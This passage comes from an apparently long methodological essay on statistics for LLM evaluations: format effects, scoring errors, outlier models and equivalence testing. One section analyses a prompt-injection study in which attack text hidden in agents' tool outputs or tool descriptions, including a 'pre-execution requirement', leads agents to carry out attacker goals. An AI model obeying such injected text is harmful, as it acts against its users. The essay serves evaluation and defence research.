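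However, the delayed version also used a much simpler schema (the specification of which fields the JSON must contain). A separate experiment varied the schema without any delay. Haiku solved 90.3% with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, 86.0% with a short list of steps, and 55.3% with the full form. Haiku therefore did at least as well with a simple schema and no delay as with the delay, so the delay may have contributed nothing. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with the list of steps, almost ten points below its delayed score, which is better evidence that the order of work matters for that model.

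A more serious problem is that the result for Sonnet did not hold up in a later check. Fan repeated the test with the full JSON form and got 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch, while scores with the short instruction and the simpler schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's servers and keeps the original figures. Even if that is right, anyone who uses the model after the change still faces a format gap, because accuracy fell by about 30 points only when the model filled in the long JSON form. The near-zero effect for Sonnet is best treated as a result for one period of testing.

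The 95% interval for Haiku's score with the short instruction, ±0.7 points, also understates the uncertainty because it reflects only variation between three runs on the same 100 problems. A different sample of 100 problems could easily move a score of about 89% by six points.

### Whether the title follows

Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* argues that a model with capacity to spare can handle the extra work of producing JSON, while one near its limit loses accuracy. But a format that harms some models and not others shows an interaction, which depends on both the model and the format. Haiku dropped 35 points between the simplest reasoning schema and the full form, on the same problems and with the same token limit. Its capacity was the same throughout, and only the format and the instructions for it changed.

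The evidence for capacity is also mixed. The paper measures capacity by accuracy on the hard mathematics problems with the short instruction. Haiku and Sonnet are almost equal on this measure, yet Haiku lost 36 points and Sonnet less than one. Among the three models that lost accuracy, those with higher starting scores lost more, which is the reverse of the prediction. Haiku had the highest starting score and GPT-4o the lowest.

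A better test in the same paper estimates each model's capacity from its scores on the other hard benchmarks, so the same results aren't used to measure both capacity and loss. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, higher capacity went with a smaller loss (p = 0.004). The pattern was stronger when Haiku's loss was measured at the high token limit instead of the low one. But the 16 combinations come from four models, which differ in developer, training and style as well as ability.

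Style may explain much of the contrast between Haiku and Sonnet. On 77 mathematics problems that both solved with the short instruction, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. Fan takes this as a sign that Sonnet has more spare capacity. It could equally mean that Haiku writes longer answers and so is more likely to hit the token limit the tester chose.

The results for Opus 4.7 are the paper's evidence that even a very strong model can reach its limit. The split was 10 to 3 on AIME and 17 to 9 on graduate science questions, which together give p = 0.024. On 500 problems from a still harder benchmark, the split was 41 to 40, and including them raises the p-value to 0.17. Fan calls the combined analysis exploratory and excludes the third benchmark, arguing that the model scored too low for an effect to show. But Opus solved 144 of those problems (28.8%) with the ordinary instruction,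 so its score had room to fall.

The experiments support a narrower claim. A long, detailed JSON form can greatly reduce accuracy on hard mathematics, some models suffer much more than others, and most of the damage for Haiku came from answers that reached the length limit before they were complete. The paper's conclusion is closer to this than its title is, since it attributes the harm to interfaces that make a model fill in fields before it has finished reasoning.

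### Simple schemas and long ones

Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics. It solved 91.8% of 500 problems in free text and gained 1.1 points when asked for JSON. Their schema had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and they allowed 8,192 tokens. Their result agrees with Fan's for the simplest reasoning schema. The 36-point loss is therefore not a general weakness of Haiku or a general effect of JSON.

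Open-weight models did lose accuracy with the simple schema. The study covers six open-weight models and four from commercial providers, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting documents). For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each combination of model, task and format, with and without software that enforced the format. Of 144 tests, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. If format made no difference, about seven would be significant by chance, split roughly evenly between losses and gains.

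These tests are not fully independent, because each model answered each question once in free text and those answers served as the baseline for all eight comparisons on a task. An unusually good free-text run would make all eight look like losses. That could not plausibly explain the whole pattern across six models and three tasks, but it could inflate the count for particular models. Qwen3-8B had significant losses in 17 of its 24 tests, while Nemotron3-nano had significant gains or losses in only 9.

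The study also lacks a detailed prose instruction like Fan's. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the prompt, because 36 of the 39 combinations with a significant loss already showed it before the software enforced anything. But many of the prompts included a grammar and worked examples along with the request for a format, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of these additions.

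Yuan and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that structured output had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, again with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. They repeated each test with five descriptions of the model's role, such as a detective or a chef, so that the result would not depend on a single wording. They applied McNemar's test for each role and combined the five p-values.

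Yuan and colleagues tested three structured formats on eight tasks and judged each of the 24 comparisons at two significance thresholds, so the 48 scenarios count every comparison twice. Format had a significant effect in two comparisons at the 0.05 threshold and in three at 0.10. Chance alone would produce about one and two, respectively. The researchers then sorted the results into causal diagrams according to whether the format, the role description or both had a significant effect, so the diagrams classify the p-values. The case for a causal reading comes from changing the format deliberately while keeping the questions the same.

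"No causal impact" is too strong for some of these comparisons. One task had only 40 questions, and JSON raised accuracy on it from 25% to 33%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the other differences were under three points, which is better evidence that a simple schema does little harm to GPT-4o's accuracy on these tasks. This is also consistent with Fan's figures, in which GPT-4o solved 56.3% of the hard problems with the short instruction and 58.7% with the two-field schema.

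The headline figure covers only GPT-4o, and some other models in the same study had large drops in accuracy. In one task, seven people swap balls several times, and the model has to say which ball one of them ends up with. GPT-4.1's accuracy on this task fell from 98.5% in plain text to 85.9% in JSON, while GPT-4o's fell from 99.2% to 96.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.1% to 60.3%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed no significant effect on any of the three tasks it was tested on, though its accuracy on the ball task was already close to 100%.

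The three studies disagree less than their titles suggest. With a two-field schema, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lose little or nothing, while several smaller open-weight models lose a lot. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that enforcing a format often helped base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and frequently harmed instruction-tuned models when they had to generate text. A claim about "JSON" needs to specify the schema, how the format is imposed and the kind of model.

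Matching also works for questions that have no correct answer. Parikh tested 44 models, changing only the form of the reply. All six models that shifted individually moved towards the most common answers, and the most original model in the panel shifted furthest. The questions stayed the same, so the change cannot be due to an easier or more familiar set.

### Scoring errors that look like weaknesses

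Even perfectly matched prompts can produce a false gap if the scoring handles some formats differently from others. Lee and colleagues first graded mathematics answers with a program that extracted the result and compared it with the correct one. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the average loss from structured formats shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points. The program had rejected 3.3% of the free-text answers that the judge accepted, but 10.5% of the Markdown answers that the judge accepted. For example, it failed on a list of solutions written as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the answer key had only the numbers.

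Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found an error that penalised a single model rather than a format. They tested how well models detect security flaws in code. Each item paired a flawed function with its repaired version, and a model earned credit only if it flagged the first and cleared the second. The prompt asked for a first line reading "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable", and a program searched for exactly that pattern.

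Ministral-3-8B often put the verdict in bold, which added asterisks before the word. The program missed 14.1% of its verdicts for this reason. A more tolerant pattern missed 0.5%, and the model's score rose from 8.3% to 11.4% with no change in its answers. The same correction changed three other models' scores by less than a percentage point. Anyone who saw only the original scores could have concluded that Ministral was unusually bad at finding flaws.

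Across 68 models, replacing the scoring program with a judge model changed the score by a median of 0.1 points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. An average across the panel would have hidden these differences, so checks on scoring have to cover each model separately, and preferably each combination of model and format.

Judge models make mistakes. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, the judge gpt-oss-120b often labeled a clear "not vulnerable" answer as "vulnerable", which cut GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4%. Another judge, Grok 4.3, returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. It is safer to run two scoring methods on the same stored answers and read the transcripts where they disagree.

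Token limits can cause the same trouble by removing the verdict. A limit that suits one model can make another look unable to do the task. With 1,024 tokens, a limit taken from an existing benchmark, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers, compared with 0.6% at 4,096 tokens. Even at 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 gave no verdict in 11% of its answers.

Testers also have to decide what to do with answers that remain unreadable. Yuan and colleagues tried both common options on Phi-3.5-mini's answers to school mathematics questions. When they counted unreadable answers as wrong, JSON lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 71.1%, a highly significant drop. When they kept only questions whose answers were all readable, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.9%, which was not significant.

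The second method has a hidden bias. The plain-text score rose from 87.9% to 91.9% because the remaining questions were easier for the model, so the comparison left out many questions on which JSON might have done the most harm. The first method measures how often a user would receive a correct answer in usable JSON, but it counts formatting failures as math errors. A study that reports both results, along with the share of unreadable answers for each model and format, lets readers see how much of a gap depends on the choice of method.

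## Removing outlier models

Once every model has a properly matched and scored format gap, an analyst can measure how much the pooled gap depends on any one model. In a leave-one-model-out analysis, the analyst repeats the whole calculation once for each model, with that model removed. The six invented models from the discussion of interactions had gaps of +2, −1, +1, +1, −2 and +60 points.

| Model removed | Mean gap of the rest (points) | Change |
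|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | |
| A | 11.8 | +1.6 |
| B | 12.4 | +2.2 |
| C | 12.0 | +1.8 |
| D | 12.0 | +1.8 |
| E | 12.6 | +2.4 |
| F | 0.2 | −10.0 |

The change depends on how far the model's gap lies from the mean and on the size of the panel:

$$\bar g_{-m}-\bar g=\frac{\bar g-g_m}{n-1}$$

Here $g_m$ is the gap for model *m*, $\bar g$ is the mean gap over all *n* models, and $\bar g_{-m}$ is the mean without model *m*. Removing F changes the mean by (10.2 − 60)/5, or −10.0 points. In a panel of 44 models whose other 43 averaged 0.2 points, removing F would lower the mean by only 1.4 points. A large panel can therefore include a model as unusual as F even if removing that model hardly changes the mean.

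The six means range from 0.2 to 12.6 points. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), which applies the same procedure to methods for analysing tables of data, calls such a range an influence diagnostic and warns against reading it as a confidence interval or a significance test. The range shows how the average would change with a slightly different panel, but it does not measure chance variation in the trials. The paper also marks every result whose sign changes after a removal. Here all six means are positive, so checking signs alone would miss that F accounts for nearly the whole gap.

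Statistical significance after a removal is also a poor guide to whether a result depends on one model, because removing a model removes data. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports an association pooled over four models that remains significant whichever model is left out. The result is weakest (p = 0.025) without GLM-5.3, but that model supplied 1,000 of the 1,600 trials. Losing that many trials would cut the test statistic from 5.19 to about 3.2 even if the association were equally strong in the other three models. The statistic fell to 2.24, so the smaller sample accounts for about two-thirds of the drop.

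### Medians and weights

An analyst can also keep all the models and use an average that outliers affect less. The median gap of the six models is +1 point, and it would still be +1 if F's gap were 20 or 80. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) measures this resistance by the breakdown value, the share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong before an estimate becomes useless. This value is about 50% for the median and close to zero for the mean of a large sample. However, the median is less precise than the mean when the data contain no outliers.

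Down-weighting is a compromise between the two. It needs a measure of spread that F can't inflate, such as the median distance of the gaps from their own median. That distance is 1.5 points here, and analysts multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 2.2 points. Suppose every model within two such spreads of the median gets full weight, and a more distant model gets a weight of two spreads divided by its distance. F's weight is then 4.4/59, or 0.075, and the weighted mean is 1.1 points. (The weights in Cochran's Q don't do this, because F's gap is about as precise as the others.)

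The common rule of excluding any model more than three standard deviations from the mean cannot exclude any model in this panel. F inflates the standard deviation so much that it lies only 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, which is the maximum possible in a panel of six. By contrast, F lies about 27 robust spreads from the median.

The robust version can be too sensitive, though. If F's gap were ten points instead of 60, it would still lie four spreads from the median, even though Cochran's Q showed no significant disagreement among the models in that case. The spread is too small because the other five gaps happen to lie closer together than their standard errors of three to five points would suggest. A rule for small panels also needs to account for the uncertainty of each gap.

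### Two outliers at once

Leave-one-model-out can fail when a panel has two outliers. Suppose model E also had a gap of +60.

| Models removed | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.5 |
| Any one of A to D | 24.2 to 24.8 |
| E or F alone | 12.6 |
| E and F | 0.8 |

Four of the six models hardly react to JSON, but this becomes clear only when both outliers are removed. Removing any one model leaves a gap of at least 12.6 points, which looks like solid evidence against JSON. Statisticians call this masking. The median, now 1.5 points, is little affected because two outliers are still a minority of six.

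The opposite problem, swamping, makes ordinary models look unusual. *Outliagnostics* (2019) describes a swamped observation as one that is an outlier only when another outlier is present. In the original panel, F pulled the weighted average up to 9.9 points, and each of the other five models was at least two standard errors from that average. Without F, Q falls from 195 to 0.7, and none of the five stands out.

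*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) uses stepwise removal to deal with masking. The analyst removes the most influential observation, recalculates everything, and repeats. In a small panel, removing each pair in turn is simpler, since 13 models form only 78 pairs.

Individual results can also have too much influence, and there are usually too many to test removing every combination. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a fast approximation to find the votes that most affected rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, then recalculated the rankings exactly without those votes. Dropping 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first. This is a worst case, and losing the same number of votes at random would rarely matter, but an analyst can learn from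 it that the lead is tiny and which votes to read.

### One attack text in two places

A study of attacks on AI agents is a good test of this because it has strong outliers in both directions. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a function that sends a payment. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed the same attack text either in the output of a tool that the attacker controlled or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before deciding which tools to use. They tested 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four suites of tasks covering banking, the messaging service Slack, travel and office work. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

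The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four suites. The gap is the rate for descriptions minus the rate for outputs, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Tool output | Tool description | Gap (points) | Attacks per location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | +65.8 | 403 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | +29.4 | 403 |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.7% | +3.1 | 175 |
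| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | +1.7 | 175 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | −0.8 | 403 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | −4.4 | 175 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | −8.0 | 175 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | −11.8 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% | −17.5 | 403 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | −26.1 | 175 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | −27.5 | 403 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% | −33.6 | 175 |
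| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | −48.1 | 175 |

A tester who attacked only through tool outputs would rank GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash as the two safest models and GPT-4.1 as the second most vulnerable. When the attack comes through descriptions instead, Gemini-3-Flash is the most vulnerable model and GPT-4.1 is among the safest.

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) change order when the location changes. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half would. Some reversals mean little because the two models have similar scores. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small, for example, are almost level on tool outputs. The number of attacks also differed, so some pairs faced different sets. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (34.5%) still change order, so those two models do not account for all of the instability.

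To test for an interaction, Sakib and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to all 6,830 attacks. Both included the model, the suite, the attacker's goal and the location as predictors, and the second also let the effect of location differ between models, like the model-by-format term in the earlier equation. The second fitted far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036.4, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The test treats attacks as independent although many share a task, but no plausible correction would make a statistic that large unremarkable. The interaction is also visible in the raw counts. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 79 times out of 175 through outputs and 10 times through descriptions, while for Mistral-Small the counts were 43 and 57.

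The same text may suit one location better than the other. The attack text contains a "pre-execution requirement" that the agent has to meet before using the tool. This makes sense in a description, but an agent reads the output only after the tool has run. An agent also sees every description, but sees the output only of tools it calls. These differences could make descriptions look more dangerous than they would with another text, though they can't explain why most of the models are more vulnerable to the attack in outputs. In a small follow-up on descriptions, the bare instruction succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the full text, so wording matters a lot.

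### What remains without the two models

Sakib and colleagues also asked how much risk a tester misses by attacking only through tool outputs. For each model and suite, they took the higher of the two success rates and subtracted the rate for tool outputs. The average difference was 9.1 points. It fell to 4.4 without Gemini-3-Flash, to 7.4 without GPT-5.4 and to 2.1 without both. They describe the last figure as a modest effect across the broader panel.

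That reading is too generous because this measure can't be negative. A model that is more vulnerable through outputs contributes zero, however large the difference. Chance also pushes the measure up. If location made no difference and attacks succeeded 45% of the time in both places, 45 attacks in each place with unrelated results would still give an average increase of about four points. Matched results usually agree more often than unrelated ones, which would shrink that figure but not to zero. Almost any interval on a measure like this would exclude zero, as the full panel's 95% interval of 1.6 to 21.1 points does.

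A tester who used only descriptions would underestimate the worst case by 15.0 points on average. Removing the two models increases that average to about 18 points.

The signed gap shows which location is riskier on average. It is −6.0 points over all 13 models and −15.7 without the two outliers. The outliers were therefore masking a difference between the locations in the other 11 models, and that difference runs in the opposite direction to what the remaining 2.1 points suggest.

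| Measure | All 13 models | Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case increase over tool outputs | +9.1 | +2.1 |
| Mean gap, counting each model equally | −6.0 | −15.7 |
| Median gap | −8.0 | −11.8 |
| Gap counting each attack equally | +1.7 | −12.2 |

The bottom row shows another problem. Five models faced 403 attacks in each location and eight faced 175, and both outliers are in the larger group. Pooling all the attacks gives 1,091 successes through descriptions and 1,034 through outputs, which suggests that descriptions are slightly riskier. Counting each model equally reverses that conclusion. Equal weights are better for a question about models, since a model shouldn't count more than twice as much just because it faced more attacks.

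The −15.7 probably overstates the gap for a typical model, because removing the two highest gaps from any list lowers its mean. A fairer check also removes the two lowest, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which leaves a mean of −10.1. Gemini-3-Flash is 4.5 robust spreads from the median, GPT-4.1 is 2.4 and GPT-5.4 is 2.3, so a rule that excludes GPT-5.4 for its distance must also exclude GPT-4.1. Excluding all three gives a mean of −12.5.

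The evidence that models differ is far stronger than the evidence that they share a direction. All these figures suggest that tool outputs are the riskier location for most of this panel, by perhaps ten points. But only nine of the 13 models have a negative gap, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time if each direction were equally likely.

### Predicting the weak location

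If each model has its own weak location, past tests might reveal it. Sakib and colleagues used three suites to pick the riskier location for each model, then attacked through it in the fourth. The choice was right in 76.9% of cases, and the attack success rate was 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for always using tool outputs. Picking the riskier location every time would have given 46.5%. The gain of 6.6 points has a 95% interval of −1.5 to +18.2, allowing for the small number of models.

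Leaving two models out also changes this result. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 were more vulnerable through descriptions in all four suites, so the method always chose correctly for them. For the other 11 models, its success rate was 0.9 points lower than that of always using tool outputs. For Qwen3-32B, for example, descriptions were riskier in banking and office work but outputs were riskier on Slack and in travel, so the method chose wrongly every time. The study therefore shows that a very strong preference carries over to new tasks, but it gives no evidence that a mild one does.

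Weak locations did not carry over to new providers. When Sakib and colleagues predicted a model's weak location only from other providers' models, the success rate was 30.5%, lower than when they always used outputs. When they instead tried five attacks in both places and then used the location where the model was weaker, the rate was 44.1%.

A small replication outside AgentDojo tested four models on four simple scenarios. Every attack placed in a description succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash, and none placed in an output did. GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable to attacks in outputs. Llama-3.3-70B's gap reversed, from −27.5 points in AgentDojo to +50 in the replication. Each rate comes from only 20 attempts, five for each scenario, and the effective sample is even smaller because randomness in word choice was turned off.

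The choice of models also matters when testing defences. In a test of three models on the banking suite, repeating the user's request lowered attack success through outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but success through descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. With no defence, the full panel's rates on that suite were 38.7% for outputs and 36.4% for descriptions, so these three models were much more vulnerable to descriptions than the panel was. The result is therefore most relevant to similar models and less informative about models like GPT-4.1.

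### A model that rarely answered

Sometimes a model's score is extreme because the model produced little to score. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked seven models to write Python code for nine tasks, each chosen for a particular kind of security flaw. Some prompts were neutral and others set the task in an industry such as healthcare or nuclear power. Two programs then scanned the code for insecure patterns.

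The scanners flagged 1.8% to 16.1% of programs, depending on the model, a range of 14.2 points before rounding. Without DeepSeek R1, the lowest rate was 11.6% and the range shrank to 4.5 points, about the same as the 4.0-point range between industries. The range is the measure of spread most sensitive to outliers because it depends only on the two most extreme values.

A good reason to leave R1 out is that it returned code for only 43% of its prompts, not that its rate is low. With neutral prompts it produced only ten programs, none of them for the three tasks that account for every flag in the study. The other models wrote code for all three. R1's score is therefore weak evidence of how securely it writes code. A seventh model, GPT-OSS 120B, returned nothing for any of the 765 prompts, so it has no rate. Anyone choosing a model still needs to know about the missing answers, which Bharadwaj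 and Chandramouleeswaran report separately.

They conclude that the choice of model has a more reliable effect than the industry in the prompt, because differences between models persist across conditions. Their detailed results support this less well than they suggest. They describe Gemma 3, which has the highest overall rate, as high everywhere. Its rate with neutral prompts was 20%, the worst in the panel, but with industry prompts it averaged about 10% over the eight industries, no higher than that of any other model that answered fully. Llama 3.3 is a better example of a persistently high rate.

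The study also applies leave-one-out to tasks and finds a case of masking. Industry prompts appeared to lower the rate of flagged code by 2.7 points, which was not significant. Removing any single task left a reduction of between 1.2 and 3.3 points, so the direction looked stable, but removing both unsafe data loading and unsafe file paths turned it into an increase of 0.4 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives another reason to check tasks as well as models. In its analysis of agent leaderboards, removing a benchmark changed estimates of how much scores vary, and why, more than removing a model did.

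### A shift across 44 models

In the studies so far, removing a model or two changed the answer, but in Parikh's study of one-word answers, much of the effect remains after removing the models whose scores changed most clearly. He measured how surprising each model's answers were compared with those of the other 43, in bits, where one more bit means that an answer is half as common. Asking for JSON lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58 bits.

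Six models had individually significant shifts after correcting for the number of tests. The largest of these was a fall of 1.31 bits for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the smallest were 0.31 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 0.45 for Qwen3. The other three were OpenAI models, with falls of 0.65 bits for GPT-5.6-Sol, 0.87 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini. These six account for nearly half of the total change. The other 38 still average about −0.14 bits, and 25 of them also fell. Because the six were all large falls, removing them weakens the remaining average more than removing models without regard to direction would. The pattern looks like a small shift in many models and a large one in a few, quite unlike model F.

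Hermes-4 fell by 0.91 bits, a larger change than in four of the six models whose changes were individually significant. Its own change was not significant because its answers vary so much from one try to the next. An analyst who defines outliers by individual significance will therefore miss models with large but noisy changes and include models with modest but precisely measured ones.

Each model's score in this study also depends on the other models in the panel. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose by 0.56 bits even though it changed its own answers less than most models. Its answers looked more unusual because the other models had moved towards the common ones. Removing one model therefore changes all the other scores, so the figure of −0.14 bits is only an approximation. A proper leave-one-model-out analysis would recalculate every score from the raw answers after each removal, as *One Table,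 Many Queries* does with its rankings.

### Rules for leaving a model out

The main objection to removing outliers is that it lets an analyst choose the result. With 13 models, dropping up to two allows 92 versions of every average. In the prompt-injection study, dropping Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 gives a mean gap of −15.7 points, while dropping GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini gives +0.4, so the choice of outliers could decide whether tool outputs appear to be at fault. *Detecting multivariate outliers* cites 2011 work by Simmons and colleagues showing that flexible decisions about outliers easily produce false positives when made after seeing the data.

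The best protection is to fix the rule for removing models in advance. *How to Classify, Detect, and Manage Univariate and Multivariate Outliers* (Leys, 2019) recommends doing so in a preregistration, a public plan filed before the study. The documentation of easystats, a collection of statistical software, gives the same advice and adds that researchers should document their choice and the reasons for it so that others can reproduce it. For a panel of models, the plan should state the measure of distance, the cutoff and the share of missing answers that disqualifies a model. It should also treat unusually high and unusually low results alike, which the worst-case measure in the prompt-injection study could not do.

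A plan can also avoid exclusions by requiring agreement between the models. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* set such a rule before its first test. It required a pooled difference of at least 20 points and a positive difference in each model, so a single extreme model could not have produced a positive finding. The invented panel would not meet this rule because B and E have slightly negative gaps. The rule suits two or three models better than 40, since in a large panel chance will usually turn at least one small gap negative.

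A plan cannot anticipate every outlier. When an unexpected one appears, an analyst can publish the result with all the models alongside the result of every removal, including those that change nothing. Readers can then see the full range and judge whether the headline result relies on a convenient removal. This takes one extra table, so there is little excuse for reporting only a single favourable removal.

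Reading the transcripts often shows whether excluding a model is justified. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav ran the same detector for repeated text over every model's essays and found 72 suspicious responses. In 43 of them, there was a complete essay behind leaked planning notes or a duplicate, and he scored the essay. The other 29, including the Gemini Flash collapses, never reached a valid ending, so he counted them as failures. With 40 instructions, using prose lowered scores by an average of 3.1 points across all models, but raised them by 0.6 when Gemini Flash was excluded. That is a good reason to doubt that prose is a general problem, but the failures were real, so the results should also include Gemini Flash's own loss of 18.1 points.

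A model removed as an outlier is often the most important finding. Leys argues that outliers can be interesting in themselves and can suggest new hypotheses. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool outputs but fell for 107 of 403 through descriptions. A report that dropped it as an outlier would hide a serious weakness from the model's users, who would have had good reason to think it was safe.

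Removing a model is wrong when the question is how much harm a format does in practice and the model is widely used. The mean of 0.2 points without F covers only the other five models, and it does not settle whether JSON is harmless even for them. Suppose a company sends 40% of its requests to F and spreads the rest evenly over the other five. Moving from plain text to JSON would raise its attack success rate by about 24 points, more than twice the pooled gap with F included.

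Removing an outlier is also risky when it is one of the newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 were all much more vulnerable through tool outputs, while the later GPT-5.4 was vulnerable only through descriptions. One model can't establish a trend, but if later models behave like GPT-5.4, an analyst who removed it to describe the typical model would be describing older models that people are about to stop using.

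## Statistically indistinguishable and practically equivalent

Attacks on the five invented models other than model F succeeded 200 times out of 1,000 in plain text and 202 times out of 1,000 in JSON. The 0.2-point gap is far from significant (p = 0.91), so the two formats are statistically indistinguishable for these models. This does not show that they are equally safe, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3.3 to +3.7 points. JSON could still be adding or preventing three successful attacks per hundred.

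Small tests often miss real differences, so treating "not significant" as "no difference" makes the smallest tests look the most reassuring. Fan found that JSON had a near-zero effect on Claude Sonnet, but the test used only 100 problems, which is too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test is a way to look for evidence against the assumption that a difference is big enough to matter, rather than against the ordinary test's assumption that there is no difference. The standard version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests, citing Donald Schuirmann's 1987 paper on comparing how much of a medicine reaches the bloodstream and a 2017 primer by Daniël Lakens.

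For the five invented models, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, before seeing the data. Suppose the team chooses 5 points.
2. Test whether the true gap could be −5 points or lower. The measured gap is 5.2 points above that limit, or 2.9 standard errors, which gives p = 0.002.
3. Test whether the true gap could be +5 points or higher. The measured gap is 4.8 points below that limit, or 2.7 standard errors, which gives p = 0.004.
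4. Conclude that the formats are equivalent within 5 points only if both p-values are below 0.05, as they are here.

Both tests pass if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, which is quicker to check. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. Here it runs from about −2.7 to +3.1 points, so the data support equivalence within a margin of 5 points but not within a margin of 2.

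This result applies to the average of the five models. Each model had only 200 attempts per format, and even the narrowest 90% interval, model A's, runs from −3.1 to +7.1 points, so none of the five passes a 5-point equivalence test by itself.

For a security decision, only the upper end of the interval may matter. A team that wants to know whether JSON is more dangerous needs only the upper test, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. These data show that JSON raises the average attack success rate by less than about 3.1 points, if at all.

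### Four possible results

A difference can be significant or not, and a test can show equivalence or not, which gives four combinations.

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval extends past the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | There is a difference, and it may be large enough to matter |
| **Not significant** | Any difference is too small to matter | The test has not settled the question |

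A significant result that fails the equivalence test isn't necessarily important. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from +1 to +4 shows an increase but doesn't show whether the increase exceeds the margin. Only an interval entirely above +2 would show that the increase matters.

Unsettled results are common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy that stores its parameters less precisely to save memory. With a margin of 2 points, 1,207 of them (71%) showed neither equivalence nor a detectable loss. The tests were too small to tell whether those copies were as good as the originals, though many people would describe them that way and some probably are.

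### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on how much a difference would matter in practice, so it can't come from a statistical formula. Gringras chose 2 percentage points as the smallest effect that could plausibly change a decision to deploy a model. The same margin can be strict for one test and lax for another, because a 2-point increase means a tenth more successful attacks when the starting rate is 20% but three times as many when it is 1%.

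A claim of equivalence can't fail if it has no margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. Six gave a number, but each number was the measured result.

A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For the 12 models that solved more than 3% of the whole benchmark, accuracy on directly translated puzzles differed between the languages by −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. On the three puzzle types whose English and Korean versions matched item by item, McNemar's test found significant differences in four models, none larger than 4.8 points. Choi and colleagues call these differences "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

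They chose 10 points because it was the tolerance they had used to set the puzzles' difficulty. That is reasonable for deciding whether the Korean puzzles belong at the same difficulty level as the English ones, but too generous for choosing a model for Korean users. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of the translated puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean, a loss of about one correct answer in ten.

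An analyst can also report the tightest margin that the data support and let readers compare it with their own. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their ability to tell altered from unaltered runs was measured by AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. In 11,216 paired trials on two models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, and the data ruled out an advantage over guessing of 0.0015 or more. For the five invented models, the tightest margin is 3.1 points, which is good enough for a reader who can tolerate 5 points but not for one who needs 2.

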